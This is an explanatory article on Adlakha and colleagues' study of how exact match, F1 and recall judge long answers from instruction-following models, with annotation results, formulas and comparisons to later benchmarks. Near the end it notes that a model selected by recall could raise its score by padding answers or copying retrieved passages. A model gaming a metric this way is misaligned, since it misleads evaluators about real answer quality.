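# Adlakha et al. on judging whether instruction-following models answer questions correctly

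## What the paper means by a correct answer, and how exact match and F1 work

Question answering is a branch of natural language processing in which a system answers questions asked in ordinary language. Researchers measure progress with datasets of questions and reference answers recorded by people. A program compares each system's output with the reference answers. For years the outputs were a few words long, and the comparison was easy. Instruction-following models (language models trained to carry out tasks described in plain language) tend to reply in full sentences and add information the user did not ask for, so the old comparison works poorly for them.

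Vaibhav Adlakha, Parishad BehnamGhader, Xing Han Lu, Nicholas Meade and Siva Reddy, of the Quebec AI institute Mila and McGill University, studied this problem in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*. They posted a preprint in July 2023 and published a revised version in the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in May 2024. They wanted to know how to score such responses cheaply and still agree with human readers. They treat correctness (whether the response gives users what they wanted to know) separately from faithfulness (whether the supplied text supports everything in the response).

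### The setting

A retriever searches Wikipedia for passages the models can use to answer the question. It turns the question and every passage into vectors and ranks the passages by their dot product with the question. The prompt contains the instruction "Please answer the following question given the following passages", then the top eight passages (four for conversations, where the earlier turns take up room), then the question. It includes no sample questions with answers, so it gives the model no indication of how long the annotators' answers would be.

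The questions come from three datasets.

| Dataset | Kind of question | Questions | Average reference answer, in words | Passages to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Real queries to Google's search engine | 3,610 | 2.16 | 21 million |
| HotpotQA | Questions that require two passages together | 7,405 | 2.46 | 5.2 million |
| TopiOCQA | Turns in an information-seeking conversation | 2,514 | 10.98 | 25.7 million |

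The four instruction-following models differ mainly in their training. Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, learned from more than 1,800 tasks written as instructions. These included the training questions of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so this one model had already seen what answers in those datasets look like. Alpaca, with 7 billion parameters, learned from demonstrations generated by GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 turbo on user data and expert annotations, in a mix it has not published. The chat version of Llama-2, also with 7 billion parameters, learned first from instruction data similar to Flan-T5's and then from dialogue. The baseline is Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a much smaller model with 220 million parameters, fine-tuned separately for each dataset.

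Reference answers are short because people find short answers easier to write and write them more consistently. The version of Natural Questions used here keeps only questions with answers of up to five tokens, as Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) explain in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*. But users tend to prefer fuller answers, and developers train chat models partly on what people prefer. A fine-tuned model such as FiD picks up the two-word style from its training data, while a chat model with no examples to imitate does not.

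Adlakha et al. also changed the maximum response length. In the preprint, they cut off every response after 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the journal version, they raised the limit to 500 and set none for GPT-3.5. Any score that is sensitive to length will behave differently between the two versions.

### Correctness, and the false extra fact

Adlakha and colleagues count a response as correct if it "accurately satisfies the user's information need". In their example, a correct response to "What is the capital of Canada?" must convey that Ottawa is the capital. They assess only the part of the response that bears directly on the question, so if the model adds the city's population, that figure doesn't affect whether the response is correct. They exclude such additions because checking every fact a model might add is hard without an all-knowing source. They leave them to the faithfulness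 test, where annotators need only compare them with the supplied passage.

The definition is clear enough until a response adds a false fact. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Canada and responds that it is Ottawa, which has ten million inhabitants. Under the definition, this response is correct. But in the journal version, annotators were to judge whether the response "is factually accurate and satisfies the information need", and an annotator who applied "factually accurate" to the whole response would reject it. In the preprint, they had only to judge whether the response satisfies the information need. Neither version gives a rule for responses that combine a correct answer with a false fact.

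The authors also had language models grade responses, using a prompt whose wording is closer to the paper's definition of a correct answer. The prompt, published in their code repository (McGill-NLP's *instruct-qa*), requires a response to include everything in the reference answer and forbids statements that contradict it, but allows extra information. A grader that followed the prompt exactly would accept an inflated population, because it contradicts nothing in the reference answer "Ottawa".

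The faithfulness half of the paper gives a rough idea of how often right answers come with false additions. Annotators compared 544 responses with the passage that contained the answer, and found 85.3% fully supported by it, 9% partly supported and 5.7% not supported at all. Right answers with false additions should fall mostly in the 9%, though not all of that group will qualify, since an unsupported statement can still be true. The models in that exercise saw only the relevant passage, so the figures do not carry over exactly. Still, a few percent of doubtful labels could obscure a small difference between two metrics, but would be unlikely to obscure a large one.

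Researchers have written different rules for judging a response that combines a right answer with inaccurate information. The annotation guide for *SMILE* (2025), a metric for question answering, is lenient and treats a response that answers the question as "clearly correct" even if its other information may not be factual. Annotators for *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark for fabricated answers, take a middle course. They label a right answer with a partly inaccurate detail "no hallucination", but write out the inaccurate words.

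Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, and an answer failed if it made even one false specific claim, even when its core was right. Annotators started from the reference answer and could consult outside sources when it did not settle a claim. The paper contrasts this standard with "reference faithfulness", under which an answer fails if it contains anything the reference answer does not support. (Adlakha and colleagues instead use "faithfulness" to mean support by the passages.) The standards give different results for the Ottawa question, as follows.

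| Response | Adlakha and colleagues' definition | Factual correctness (Valjakka and colleagues) | Reference faithfulness (Valjakka and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ottawa, with its true population | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Ottawa, with a false population | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Toronto | Fail | Fail | Fail |

An older proposal judges additions by their relevance. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) let a new answer replace the reference if it keeps all the relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. When asked which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, one system added immunosuppressive medication to the reference answer "HIV/AIDS", and their raters gave it full credit. A rater would have to decide whether Ottawa's population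 is relevant or superfluous.

The narrow definition is reasonable for checking whether a model found the answer. It is also the only one that can be tested by comparison with a short reference answer, since "Ottawa" doesn't include any information about population. But it is a poor guide to whether a user can rely on the whole response.

A second weakness of the definition is that some questions express more than one "information need". Min and colleagues give the query "who has the most superbowl rings", which could be about players, anyone including coaches, or teams. Their three raters all found it ambiguous but disagreed about which readings were valid. Min and colleagues therefore let raters choose between "definitely correct", "possibly correct" and "definitely incorrect", whereas Adlakha and colleagues ask for a yes or a no. Min and colleagues also argued that the field needs definitions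 of correctness that are not binary.

### Exact match, precision, recall and F1

The two traditional metrics, exact match and F1, compare strings of text. The scoring program first normalises the response and the reference answer by putting them in lower case, deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and removing surplus spaces. It then splits each text at the spaces into a list of tokens, which here are words.

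Exact match is 1 if the two normalised strings are identical and 0 if they differ in any way. F1 allows partial credit. It ignores word order and starts from the number of tokens that the response and the reference answer share, where a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both:

- precision = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the response
- recall = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the reference answer
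- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be. If the response and the reference share no tokens, F1 is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the program scores the response against each and keeps the best score. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

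Adlakha and colleagues use the question "Where are One Direction from?" to illustrate the problem. The reference answer is "London, England", and GPT-3.5's response begins "One Direction are from London, England". After normalisation, this opening has six tokens, including both tokens of the reference answer. Its precision is therefore 2/6, its recall is 2/2, and its F1 is 0.5. Its exact match score is 0, although a reader would learn the same thing from either text. The full response also names Mullingar, in Ireland, and its F1 is 0.36. Adlakha and colleagues accept the Mullingar claim as true, though the supplied passage does not support it, so the full response scores lower even though it is no less correct by their definition.

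Substituting the first two formulas into the third shows why:

- F1 = 2 × shared tokens ÷ (tokens in the response + tokens in the reference answer)

Once a response contains the whole reference answer, every further word lowers its F1 score by increasing the denominator. Such a response scores at least 0.5 only if it is at most three times as long as the reference answer, and the opening words of the One Direction response score exactly 0.5. A 20-token sentence that contains a two-token reference answer scores 0.18. If the reference answer had eleven tokens, about the TopiOCQA average, a response of the same length would score 0.71. F1 therefore penalizes additions whether they are true or false, much as the reference-faithfulness standard does. Exact match is harsher, because putting a two-word answer into a sentence is enough to reduce the score to 0.

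F1 can also be too generous. Bulian and colleagues cite a question about the weather in Southern California whose reference answer is "infrequent rain". The answer "rain" has precision 1 and recall 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67, even though leaving out "infrequent" changes the meaning.

### Metrics made for copied spans

Both metrics come from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues built from 536 Wikipedia articles (*SQuAD*, 2016). It has 107,785 questions, and the answer to each is a span, a stretch of text in an accompanying passage. Crowdworkers marked the shortest span that answered the question, and a system had to select a span from the same passage. The dataset's creators named ease of evaluation as a benefit of this design. Since the system and the crowdworker took their words from the same text, a right answer would usually match in wording, and disagreements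 would mostly be about where the span should begin and end. F1 penalizes those differences less than exact match does.

Exact match was strict even here. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's, the answers got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words. For example, "monsoon trough" scored against "movement of the monsoon trough" gets an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.67.

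Researchers then applied the metrics to open-domain question answering, where a system has to find its own evidence, as Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) also describe in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. Correct answers could now vary more in wording, and researchers knew well before Adlakha and colleagues began that exact match rejected some of them. In a 2020 competition that Min and colleagues report on, three raters re-examined the answers that exact match had graded. If we count only the answers the raters found definitely correct, most systems' accuracy rose by 17% to 25% in relative terms; one of the leading systems went from 54.0% to 65.8%. Min and colleagues then examined some of the rejected answers, and a typical one was "about 930 BCE" where the reference had "around 930 BCE".

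A strict metric does little harm to a comparison if it is equally strict with every system, but in that competition exact match was not quite equally strict. Of the two best systems under 500 megabytes, one led by 33.4% to 32.1% on exact match but trailed by 39.4% to 42.2% when people judged the answers. Most of the systems in the competition had been trained on short reference answers and gave short answers, so their answers differed mainly in wording. A chat model also gives longer answers than FiD, and the extra length lowers its scores on both exact match and F1.

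## What human annotators accepted that exact match and F1 rejected

Adlakha and colleagues had people label 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect, then compared the labels with the exact match and F1 scores to measure how often the two metrics fail on long responses.

### The annotation study

Adlakha et al. took 100 questions from each of the three datasets and collected the responses of all four instruction-following models. They used only questions for which the retriever had found the gold passage (the passage known to contain the answer), so that they could attribute wrong responses to the model rather than the retriever.

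This condition makes the sample easier than the full datasets. The retriever found the gold passage for 79% of the questions in HotpotQA and 62% in TopiOCQA, but only 37% in Natural Questions. In the preprint, FiD's exact match score on Natural Questions is 66% on the labelled sample and 47% on the whole dataset. The sample is suitable for testing metrics, but it overstates how often the models are right in ordinary use.

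Four graduate students in natural language processing, hired for the task, annotated the responses. They saw the question (or the conversation so far), the reference answer and the response, but not the name of the model. Two students labelled each response, and a third label decided where they disagreed. The first two agreed on 92.42% of the responses, so about 91 needed a third label.

Raw agreement can look high just because most responses are correct. The authors therefore also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

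- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The students accepted about 80% of the responses. Two people labeling at random in that proportion would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The students agreed about 92% of the time, which is 24 of the 32 points between chance and perfect agreement and close to the reported kappa of 76.4%. This is good agreement for a task with no written rule for half-right responses.

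The preprint's study was smaller, covering 900 responses from three models, without Llama-2. Adlakha and colleagues labelled the responses themselves, with 92.7% agreement. This design is weaker because they had a view about the metrics, and hiding the model's name does little when one model writes sentences and another writes two words. But there is no sign that they were lenient. They accepted 81% of the responses, and the hired students accepted 80% of a somewhat different set.

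In both versions the annotators could see the reference answer, and an annotator who doesn't know the subject has little else to judge by. This probably biased some labels towards the reference, but the annotators still accepted some answers that differed from it. One question in the preprint was who played in the Stanley Cup finals "last year", and the reference answers are the Nashville Predators and the Pittsburgh Penguins. GPT-3.5 named the 2018 finalists, the Washington Capitals and the Vegas Golden Knights. The annotators accepted this because the right answer depends on when someone asks.

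### How many correct responses the metrics rejected

The students judged 961 responses correct and 239 incorrect. Exact match rejected about 750 (78%) of the correct responses, giving them a score of 0, and accepted only one of the incorrect ones. A response that exact match accepts is therefore almost always correct. Rejection is weak evidence of an error, since about three quarters of the rejected responses were correct.

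F1 scores are harder to interpret as correct or incorrect. Correct responses had a mean F1 of 0.45 and a median of 0.33, while incorrect responses had a mean of 0.10 and a median of 0. F1 separates the two groups on average, but at least half of the correct responses scored 0.33 or lower out of a possible 1.

Adlakha et al. treat an F1 score of at least 0.5 as a verdict of "correct". They first report that F1 has an accuracy of 39% on the responses that annotators judged correct, and a few lines later that its false negative rate is 39%. These figures should add up to 100%, because the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that a metric rejects. The second figure must be the mistake, since the correct responses have a median F1 of 0.33, which puts at least half of them below 0.5, and 448 of the 961 (47%) score 0.3 or less. The false negative rate must then be about 61%, or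 some 586 responses. McGill-NLP has released the responses and labels, so readers can recompute the exact number.

The slip makes F1 look much better than it was, because a false negative rate of 39% would be half that of exact match, while the actual rate of 61% is not far below it. The reported false positive rate was 3.8% of the incorrect responses, or about nine cases. The authors considered false positives too rare to analyse and looked only at the false negatives.

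### Why correct responses scored low

Adlakha et al. sorted the 448 correct responses with an F1 of 0.3 or less by the reason for the low score, using categories adapted from Kamalloo et al. and Min et al. In the journal version, 60.81% of the cases were "more elaborate answers", which contain the reference answer and add to it. Another 10.81% were answers to open-ended questions, which have many possible correct answers. The preprint gives a count for every category, from a smaller set of 293 responses.

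| Reason for the low score | Example | Share in the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| More elaborate answer | "yes" and "yes, he is member of the band" | 55.6% |
| Open-ended question | What the Watergate scandal was | 14.0% |
| Response lists several reference answers at once | All the north-eastern US states, where each reference answer is one state | 7.2% |
| Reference omits some valid names | The cast of a film | 4.4% |
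| Ambiguous question | Who won NFL coach of the year, with no year given | 4.1% |
| Place given in more or less detail | "Vancouver" and "British Columbia, Canada" | 3.4% |
| Response gives a sufficient part of the reference | One or two of a singer's songs, where the reference lists five or six | 3.4% |
| Synonym | "from India" and "Indian nationality" | 2.7% |
| Number written differently | "four seasons" and "4 seasons" | 2.0% |
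| Date given in more or less detail | "August 25, 1939" and "1939" | 1.4% |
| Variant of a name | "John Kennedy" and "John F Kennedy" | 0.3% |

In the remaining four cases (1.4%) the reference answer itself was wrong.

A HotpotQA question shows how an elaborate answer loses its credit. It asks at which theater the composer and lyricist of the musical *Big Fish* is a residential artist, and the reference answer is "Ars Nova Theater". Alpaca replied with a full sentence that repeats the question, names the composer as Andrew Lippa, and gives the Ars Nova Theater in New York City. After normalisation the sentence has 20 tokens, of which three match the reference:

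- precision = 3/20 = 0.15
- recall = 3/3 = 1
- F1 = 2 × 3 ÷ (20 + 3) = 0.26

Most of the loss comes from restating the question rather than from adding facts. Eleven of the 20 tokens in Alpaca's answer only restate the question, and six add new information (the composer's name and "in New York City"). Without those six, its F1 would have been 0.35, still below the 0.5 threshold, so a model can fail just by restating the question before it answers.

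The list of states scored low for a different reason. GPT-3.5 named nine states in one sentence, and all nine were in the reference. But the dataset stores them as nine alternative answers, and the scoring program compares the response with each one and keeps the highest score. The complete list therefore got an F1 of 0.20, while "New York" alone would have scored 1.

Length probably matters in more than 60.81% of the cases. Some of the example pairs in the smaller categories would score above 0.3 if the response were as short as the example. "John F Kennedy" against "John Kennedy" has an F1 of 0.8, and "4 seasons" against "four seasons" has 0.5. The real responses in those categories must have contained more words, or differed from the reference in some other way too.

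However, the cut-off selects for long responses. A response that contains all of a two-token reference answer needs at least 12 tokens to score 0.3 or lower on F1. The analysis left out about 140 correct responses that scored between 0.3 and 0.5, and we expect some of these to be shorter. The percentages therefore describe F1's worst failures and may not hold for its other failures.

The share of elaborate answers rose from 55.63% in the preprint to 60.81% in the journal version. An increase is expected because the journal version added Llama-2, which is verbose, and raised the limit on response length from 50 tokens to 500.

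### The effect on comparisons between models

The preprint also reports the metric scores beside the human judgments, including those for the fine-tuned baseline, FiD, so readers can see whether the metrics were equally strict with every model. Each row below covers 100 responses, and all scores are percentages. The GPT-4 judge is GPT-4 prompted to judge whether the response is correct.

| Dataset | Model | Exact match | F1 | Recall | GPT-4 judge | Human |
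|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | FiD | 66 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 72 | 82 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 1 | 21.2 | 87.1 | 89 | 93 |
| | Flan-T5 | 65 | 72.2 | 77.7 | 81 | 89 |
| | Alpaca | 11 | 26.5 | 59.9 | 64 | 74 |
| HotpotQA | FiD | 55 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 70 | 77 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 8 | 27.3 | 78.8 | 81 | 82 |
| | Flan-T5 | 65 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 86 | 94 |
| | Alpaca | 21 | 42.0 | 69.0 | 68 | 77 |
| TopiOCQA | FiD | 37 | 61.5 | 63.6 | 57 | 75 |
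| | GPT-3.5 | 4 | 44.9 | 79.4 | 84 | 88 |
| | Flan-T5 | 29 | 52.9 | 63.0 | 60 | 77 |
| | Alpaca | 7 | 32.9 | 44.2 | 41 | 52 |

On Natural Questions, FiD has the highest exact match score, at 66%, and GPT-3.5 the lowest, at 1%. The annotators accepted 93% of GPT-3.5's answers, the most for any model, and 82% of FiD's, which placed it third. In all three datasets, GPT-3.5 ranks last on exact match but first or second by the annotators' judgment. F1 also underrates GPT-3.5, though less severely, ranking it last on two datasets and third on TopiOCQA, where the reference answers are longer and a full-sentence answer loses fewer points.

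If we combine the three datasets and assume that the annotators accepted every exact match, we can estimate that exact match rejected about 32% of FiD's correct responses, 39% of Flan-T5's, 81% of Alpaca's and 95% of GPT-3.5's. FiD and Flan-T5 had been trained on short reference answers like those in the datasets. The headline figure of 78% is an average over the models tested, so it would have been lower with more models like Flan-T5 and well above 90% with chat models alone.

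Each row has only 100 responses, so the smaller differences in the human column are not reliable. GPT-3.5's lead of four points over Flan-T5 on Natural Questions could easily be chance, as could Flan-T5's lead of two points over FiD on TopiOCQA. GPT-3.5's lead of 11 points over FiD on Natural Questions is more reliable. Exact match instead puts GPT-3.5 behind FiD by 65 points, and that contrast with the human judgments is far too large to come from sampling.

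The comparison with FiD also reflects a difference in input, since FiD read up to 100 passages per question and the other models read at most eight. This difference affects which system answers better, but it does not explain why exact match and the annotators disagree about the same responses.

### How much F1 depends on the length of the answer

The study covers short factual questions about Wikipedia and models that were current in 2023, with one response from each model to each question. The share of correct responses that F1 rejects will differ for other questions and models. But the effect of length follows from the F1 formula, and it appears wherever researchers have varied length and held the rest roughly constant.

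The journal version of the paper let Llama-2 write longer responses than the earlier version did. On all of Natural Questions, Llama-2's F1 fell from 11.9% to 9.8% while its recall rose from 52.4% to 59.3%, so it included the reference answer more often but scored worse on F1. F1 also fell and recall also rose on HotpotQA and TopiOCQA. The higher length limit is the likely cause, although other things may have changed between the versions.

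Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) made the comparison deliberately in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*. They study how well AI systems recall information from long histories, and one of their tests is LoCoMo, a set of questions about conversations that span many sessions. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the full conversation and changed only the prompt that asks for the answer.

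| Answering prompt | F1 on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| Prompt from the paper on SimpleMem, a memory system | 18.7% |
| Prompt from the LoCoMo paper | 36.1% |
| Prompt that asks for a terse answer | 52.9% |

The score almost tripled with no change to the model or to the information it had. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole 34-point difference to wording. In their example, the reference answer is "Sweden", and the response "Sweden" scores 1 while "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40. (The longer response would score 0.50 under the normalisation that Adlakha and colleagues use, which deletes "the".) They report only F1 for the three prompts, so part of the difference could still come from better answers, but a request for brevity seems unlikely to make a model so much more knowledgeable. When two papers use different prompts, a difference between their F1 scores may come from the prompts.

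Even very small changes in answer length can affect F1 when the reference answers are short. *Where Prefill Expert Reduction Hurts MoE Models* (2026) describes an attempt to save computation in Qwen3, a model that passes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". The researchers halved the number of experts used while the model read the prompt, and tested it on 2,000 HotpotQA questions. Precision fell by 4.87 points and recall by only 1.09, while the average answer grew from 2.33 words to 2.49. The model still found nearly as many answers, but a reader who saw only F1 would have inferred a larger loss of ability. The prompt in this case did ask for a short answer, so it is fair to count the extra words as a fault, but a different one from being wrong.

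F1 does better when the systems being compared write in a similar style. In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked six memory systems on LoCoMo by F1 and by a model judge with three different prompts. They describe the disagreement as significant, but no system moved by more than one place. The sizes of the gaps were less reliable than the order. AMem's F1 was 0.116, less than half of SimpleMem's 0.268, but the judge scored AMem at 0.480 and SimpleMem at 0.294 with the first prompt. This is weaker evidence than the annotation study because it compares F1 with a model's judgments rather than a person's.

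The choice of threshold also affects how well F1 agrees with human judgment. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) tested many automatic metrics against one person's labels of answers to 300 factual questions from two other datasets, TriviaQA and AmbigQA. It placed exact match in the bad group and F1 in the medium group, but with an F1 threshold of 0.2, far below the 0.5 that Adlakha and colleagues use. A low threshold avoids rejecting correct answers for being long, but it also accepts wrong answers that share a few words with the reference.

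Some benchmark designers now treat both metrics as secondary. *MUDDLE* (2026), which tests how well models understand long documents, uses a model judge for its main score, on the grounds that word overlap understates correctness, especially for wordy models. Its designers still report exact match and F1 because anyone can reproduce them exactly.

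## Recall as a measure of correctness

Most of these correct responses scored low on F1 because they contained words beyond the reference answer. Adlakha and colleagues therefore proposed dropping precision and keeping recall, the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear in the response. Extra words don't lower recall, because the formula doesn't include the response's length. Alpaca's 20-token sentence about the Ars Nova Theater scores 0.26 on F1 and 1 on recall, and GPT-3.5's list of nine states scores 0.20 and 1.

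*Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024), which describes a software library for testing language models, also uses recall to measure whether the response contains the answer and precision to penalize verbosity.

### Strict recall

Some researchers were already using a stricter rule, which Adlakha and colleagues call "strict recall". In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues tested how much language models remember about obscure people and things. They counted a response as correct if any part of it exactly matched one of the reference answers. Nelson Liu and colleagues used a similar rule in *Lost in the Middle* (2023), a study of how models use long inputs.

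If the reference answer is "John Kennedy" and the response is "John F Kennedy", strict recall is 0 because the initial separates the two words. Token recall is 2/2 = 1, but it ignores word order, so "Kennedy met John Lennon" would also score 1. Strict recall can also produce false matches if a program searches for characters rather than whole words, because it will find "Niger" in "Nigeria".

The choice between recall and strict recall matters most when reference answers are long, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a whole sentence word for word. In the preprint's labelled sample from TopiOCQA, where reference answers average eleven words, Adlakha and colleagues judged 88% of GPT-3.5's responses correct. The model's recall was 79%, but its strict recall was only 46%. On Natural Questions, where reference answers average about two words, recall was 87% and strict recall was 83%.

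### The test against human labels

A good metric should give higher scores to the responses that people judged correct. To test this, Adlakha and colleagues compared metric scores with human labels across the 1,200 individual responses, using two correlation coefficients. Comparing how the metric and people rank the four models would not work, because four models can be ordered in only 24 ways. A metric would have a 1 in 12 chance of matching or exactly reversing the human order by luck, so even a perfect match would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

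Spearman's coefficient replaces each score with its rank, gives tied scores the average of their ranks, and then computes an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's coefficient looks at pairs of responses. Here a pair is concordant if the correct response has the higher score, and discordant if the incorrect one does. The version they used, tau-b, adjusts for ties:

- tau-b = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ √(pairs with different scores × pairs with different labels)

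The adjustment matters because the labels have only two values, so most pairs are tied on the label. The table gives the results for metrics that compare words, with coefficients multiplied by 100. ROUGE-L and METEOR come from research on summarization and translation, and take word order into account.

| Metric | Spearman | Kendall tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| Precision | 43.9 | 37.6 |
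| ROUGE-L | 45.9 | 38.8 |
| F1 | 47.3 | 40.2 |
| METEOR | 48.2 | 39.8 |
| Strict recall | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Recall | 60.0 | 55.6 |

Recall ranks first on both coefficients. It also separates correct from incorrect responses more widely than F1 does. Mean recall is 0.85 for correct responses and 0.23 for incorrect ones, a gap of 0.62, while the gap for F1 is 0.35.

The two coefficients are identical for exact match and strict recall because these metrics only say yes or no. Each response then falls into one of four groups: correct and accepted (a), correct and rejected (b), incorrect and accepted (c), or incorrect and rejected (d). Both coefficients reduce to the same formula:

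- (a × d − b × c) ÷ √((a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d))

Exact match accepted about 211 of the 961 correct responses and one of the 239 incorrect ones. This formula then gives a coefficient of about 23, but the paper reports 27.3. The preprint's 900 responses, which did not include Llama-2, would give 26 or 27. The journal version's coefficients may cover fewer responses than the text suggests, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Exact match ranks last among these metrics at either value.

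The coefficients also favor metrics with few distinct scores. A metric that gave every response a different score and ranked all the correct ones above all the incorrect ones would reach only 69 on Spearman and about 57 on Kendall, because the labels have two values. A perfect yes/no metric would reach 100. F1 takes many values, while recall is exactly 1 for at least half of the correct responses and exactly 0 for at least half of the incorrect ones. This difference probably explains some of recall's lead over F1, but the gap between the averages suggests that much of the lead is real.

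Recall is less reliable as an estimate of how many responses are correct. Based on the averages, mean recall over the labelled responses was about 73%, while the annotators accepted 80% of them. Incomplete recall on correct responses lowered the mean by about 12 points, and recall above zero on incorrect responses raised it by about 5, so the two errors partly cancelled out. They may not cancel to the same extent for another model or dataset.

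### The comparison with FiD on the full datasets

Adlakha and colleagues then used recall to compare the models on all the questions, most of which no annotator had seen. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Natural Questions: exact match | Recall | HotpotQA: exact match | Recall | TopiOCQA: exact match | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 46.57 | 54.45 | 48.43 | 60.55 | 36.48 | 61.64 |
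| Flan-T5 | 41.16 | 54.03 | 58.12 | 71.28 | 18.34 | 52.54 |
| Alpaca | 8.84 | 48.82 | 16.27 | 57.53 | 5.85 | 43.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.41 | 57.98 | 5.66 | 66.77 | 2.70 | 67.39 |
| Llama-2 | 0.64 | 59.28 | 1.39 | 69.75 | 0.95 | 61.40 |

On Natural Questions, FiD scores 45 points higher than GPT-3.5 on exact match but lower on recall. GPT-3.5 also has higher recall than FiD on the other two datasets. Adlakha and colleagues report GPT-3.5's leads in recall as relative differences of 6.48%, 10.27% and 9.33%, which correspond to 3.5, 6.2 and 5.8 percentage points.

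These leads are small enough for a modest bias in the metric to matter. On the preprint's labelled sample, GPT-3.5 led FiD by 14 points on Natural Questions, 10 on HotpotQA and 16 on TopiOCQA when scored by recall, but by 11, 5 and 13 when scored by the annotators. Recall overstated the lead by 3 to 5 points, although 100 questions per dataset are too few to measure the bias precisely. If the same bias applies to the full datasets, it could account for nearly all of GPT-3.5's lead on Natural Questions and most of its lead on HotpotQA. The paper's more cautious conclusion, that instruction-following models can do about as well as a model fine-tuned for the task, does not depend on these few points.

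### Responses that recall scores wrongly

Recall checks whether the words of the reference answer appear in a response, regardless of what the response means. "Ottawa is not the capital of Canada" contains the reference answer "Ottawa", so it scores 1. Adlakha and colleagues acknowledge that recall may give a statement and its negation the same score, but reply that question-answering models tend to answer in the affirmative. That defense is reasonable for ordinary responses to questions like this one.

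Recall can score a wrong answer as correct when a question offers a choice, even if the response contains no negation. One HotpotQA question asks which 2008 documentary, *Pond Hockey* or *I.O.U.S.A.*, deals with fiscal issues. In a response that Adlakha and colleagues collected for their faithfulness study, Alpaca answered *Pond Hockey*, then added that *I.O.U.S.A.* is about the national debt. The reference answer is *I.O.U.S.A.*, so recall would be 1 even though Alpaca chose the wrong film.

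A correct answer can also get low recall because of its wording. Asked what the Watergate scandal was, Flan-T5 responded that it was a political scandal involving Nixon's administration, which led to Nixon's resignation. The annotators accepted this. The reference answer describes "clandestine and often illegal activities" by members of the administration, and has 15 tokens after normalization. Only four of them appear in the response ("was", "of", "Nixon" and "administration"), so recall is 4/15, or 0.27. The false response "It was a break-in undertaken by members of the Kennedy administration" would score higher, at 0.47, because it shares seven tokens with the reference, most of them common words.

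Short reference answers have the same problem when the response uses a synonym or a more general term. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* gives the example of a question about who lives in the imperial palace in Tokyo. The reference answer is "the Imperial Family", so the response "the emperor and his relatives" would have a recall of 0. In the preprint, the annotators accepted "lizard" as an animal that lives in the Great Victoria Desert, although the reference lists several species, including a skink and a goanna, without using the word "lizard".

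Recall may be too generous for questions that ask for a list. If the program keeps the best score over the nine alternative answers, GPT-3.5's complete list of north-eastern states scores 1, but so does "Vermont" alone, or Vermont followed by eight states from elsewhere. Recall scored this way cannot measure whether a list is complete. FlexRAG, a library for systems that answer questions from retrieved passages, applies the same rule to recall. The leniency has precedent, since Kamalloo and colleagues also accepted an answer to a list question if it matched at least one reference answer.

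The most extreme way to raise recall would be to copy out all the retrieved passages. Adlakha et al. concede that their metrics are easy to manipulate. They discuss copying in connection with their faithfulness metric, but it would raise recall too. On HotpotQA, the retriever found the gold passages for 79% of the questions. Except on yes-or-no questions, copying those passages would usually reproduce the reference answer, so a program that copied everything might score higher than the best model, Flan-T5, which scored 71%. None of the models they tested did this. The weakness matters more if developers train or select models by recall, because a model can then raise its score by adding any text that might contain the answer.

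A model that declines to answer gets almost no credit under recall. Adlakha and colleagues reran the models with an added instruction to respond "I don't know" if the passages neither contained nor implied the answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5's recall fell from 57.98% to 34.10% and Llama-2's from 59.28% to 44.03%. Flan-T5's fell by only 3.5 points and Alpaca's by less than one.

Some of this loss is deserved, because GPT-3.5 declined to answer 39% of the questions for which the retriever had found the gold passage, up from 2% under the original instruction. But the retriever missed the gold passage for 63% of the questions, and in many of those cases "I don't know" may be the most useful honest response. Recall scores that response the same as a false answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. The new instruction also puts GPT-3.5 20 points behind FiD, so its lead in the main comparison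 depends on a prompt that did not mention declining.

### Whether longer responses gain an unfair advantage

Adding text to a response can raise its recall but never lower it. The higher limit on response length in the journal version shows how much this can matter. Each cell below gives the percentage recall in the preprint, then in the journal version.

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TopiOCQA |
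|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 54.03 → 54.03 | 71.28 → 71.28 | 52.54 → 52.54 |
| Alpaca | 46.23 → 48.82 | 56.76 → 57.53 | 41.30 → 43.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.56 → 57.98 | 66.77 → 66.77 | 66.72 → 67.39 |
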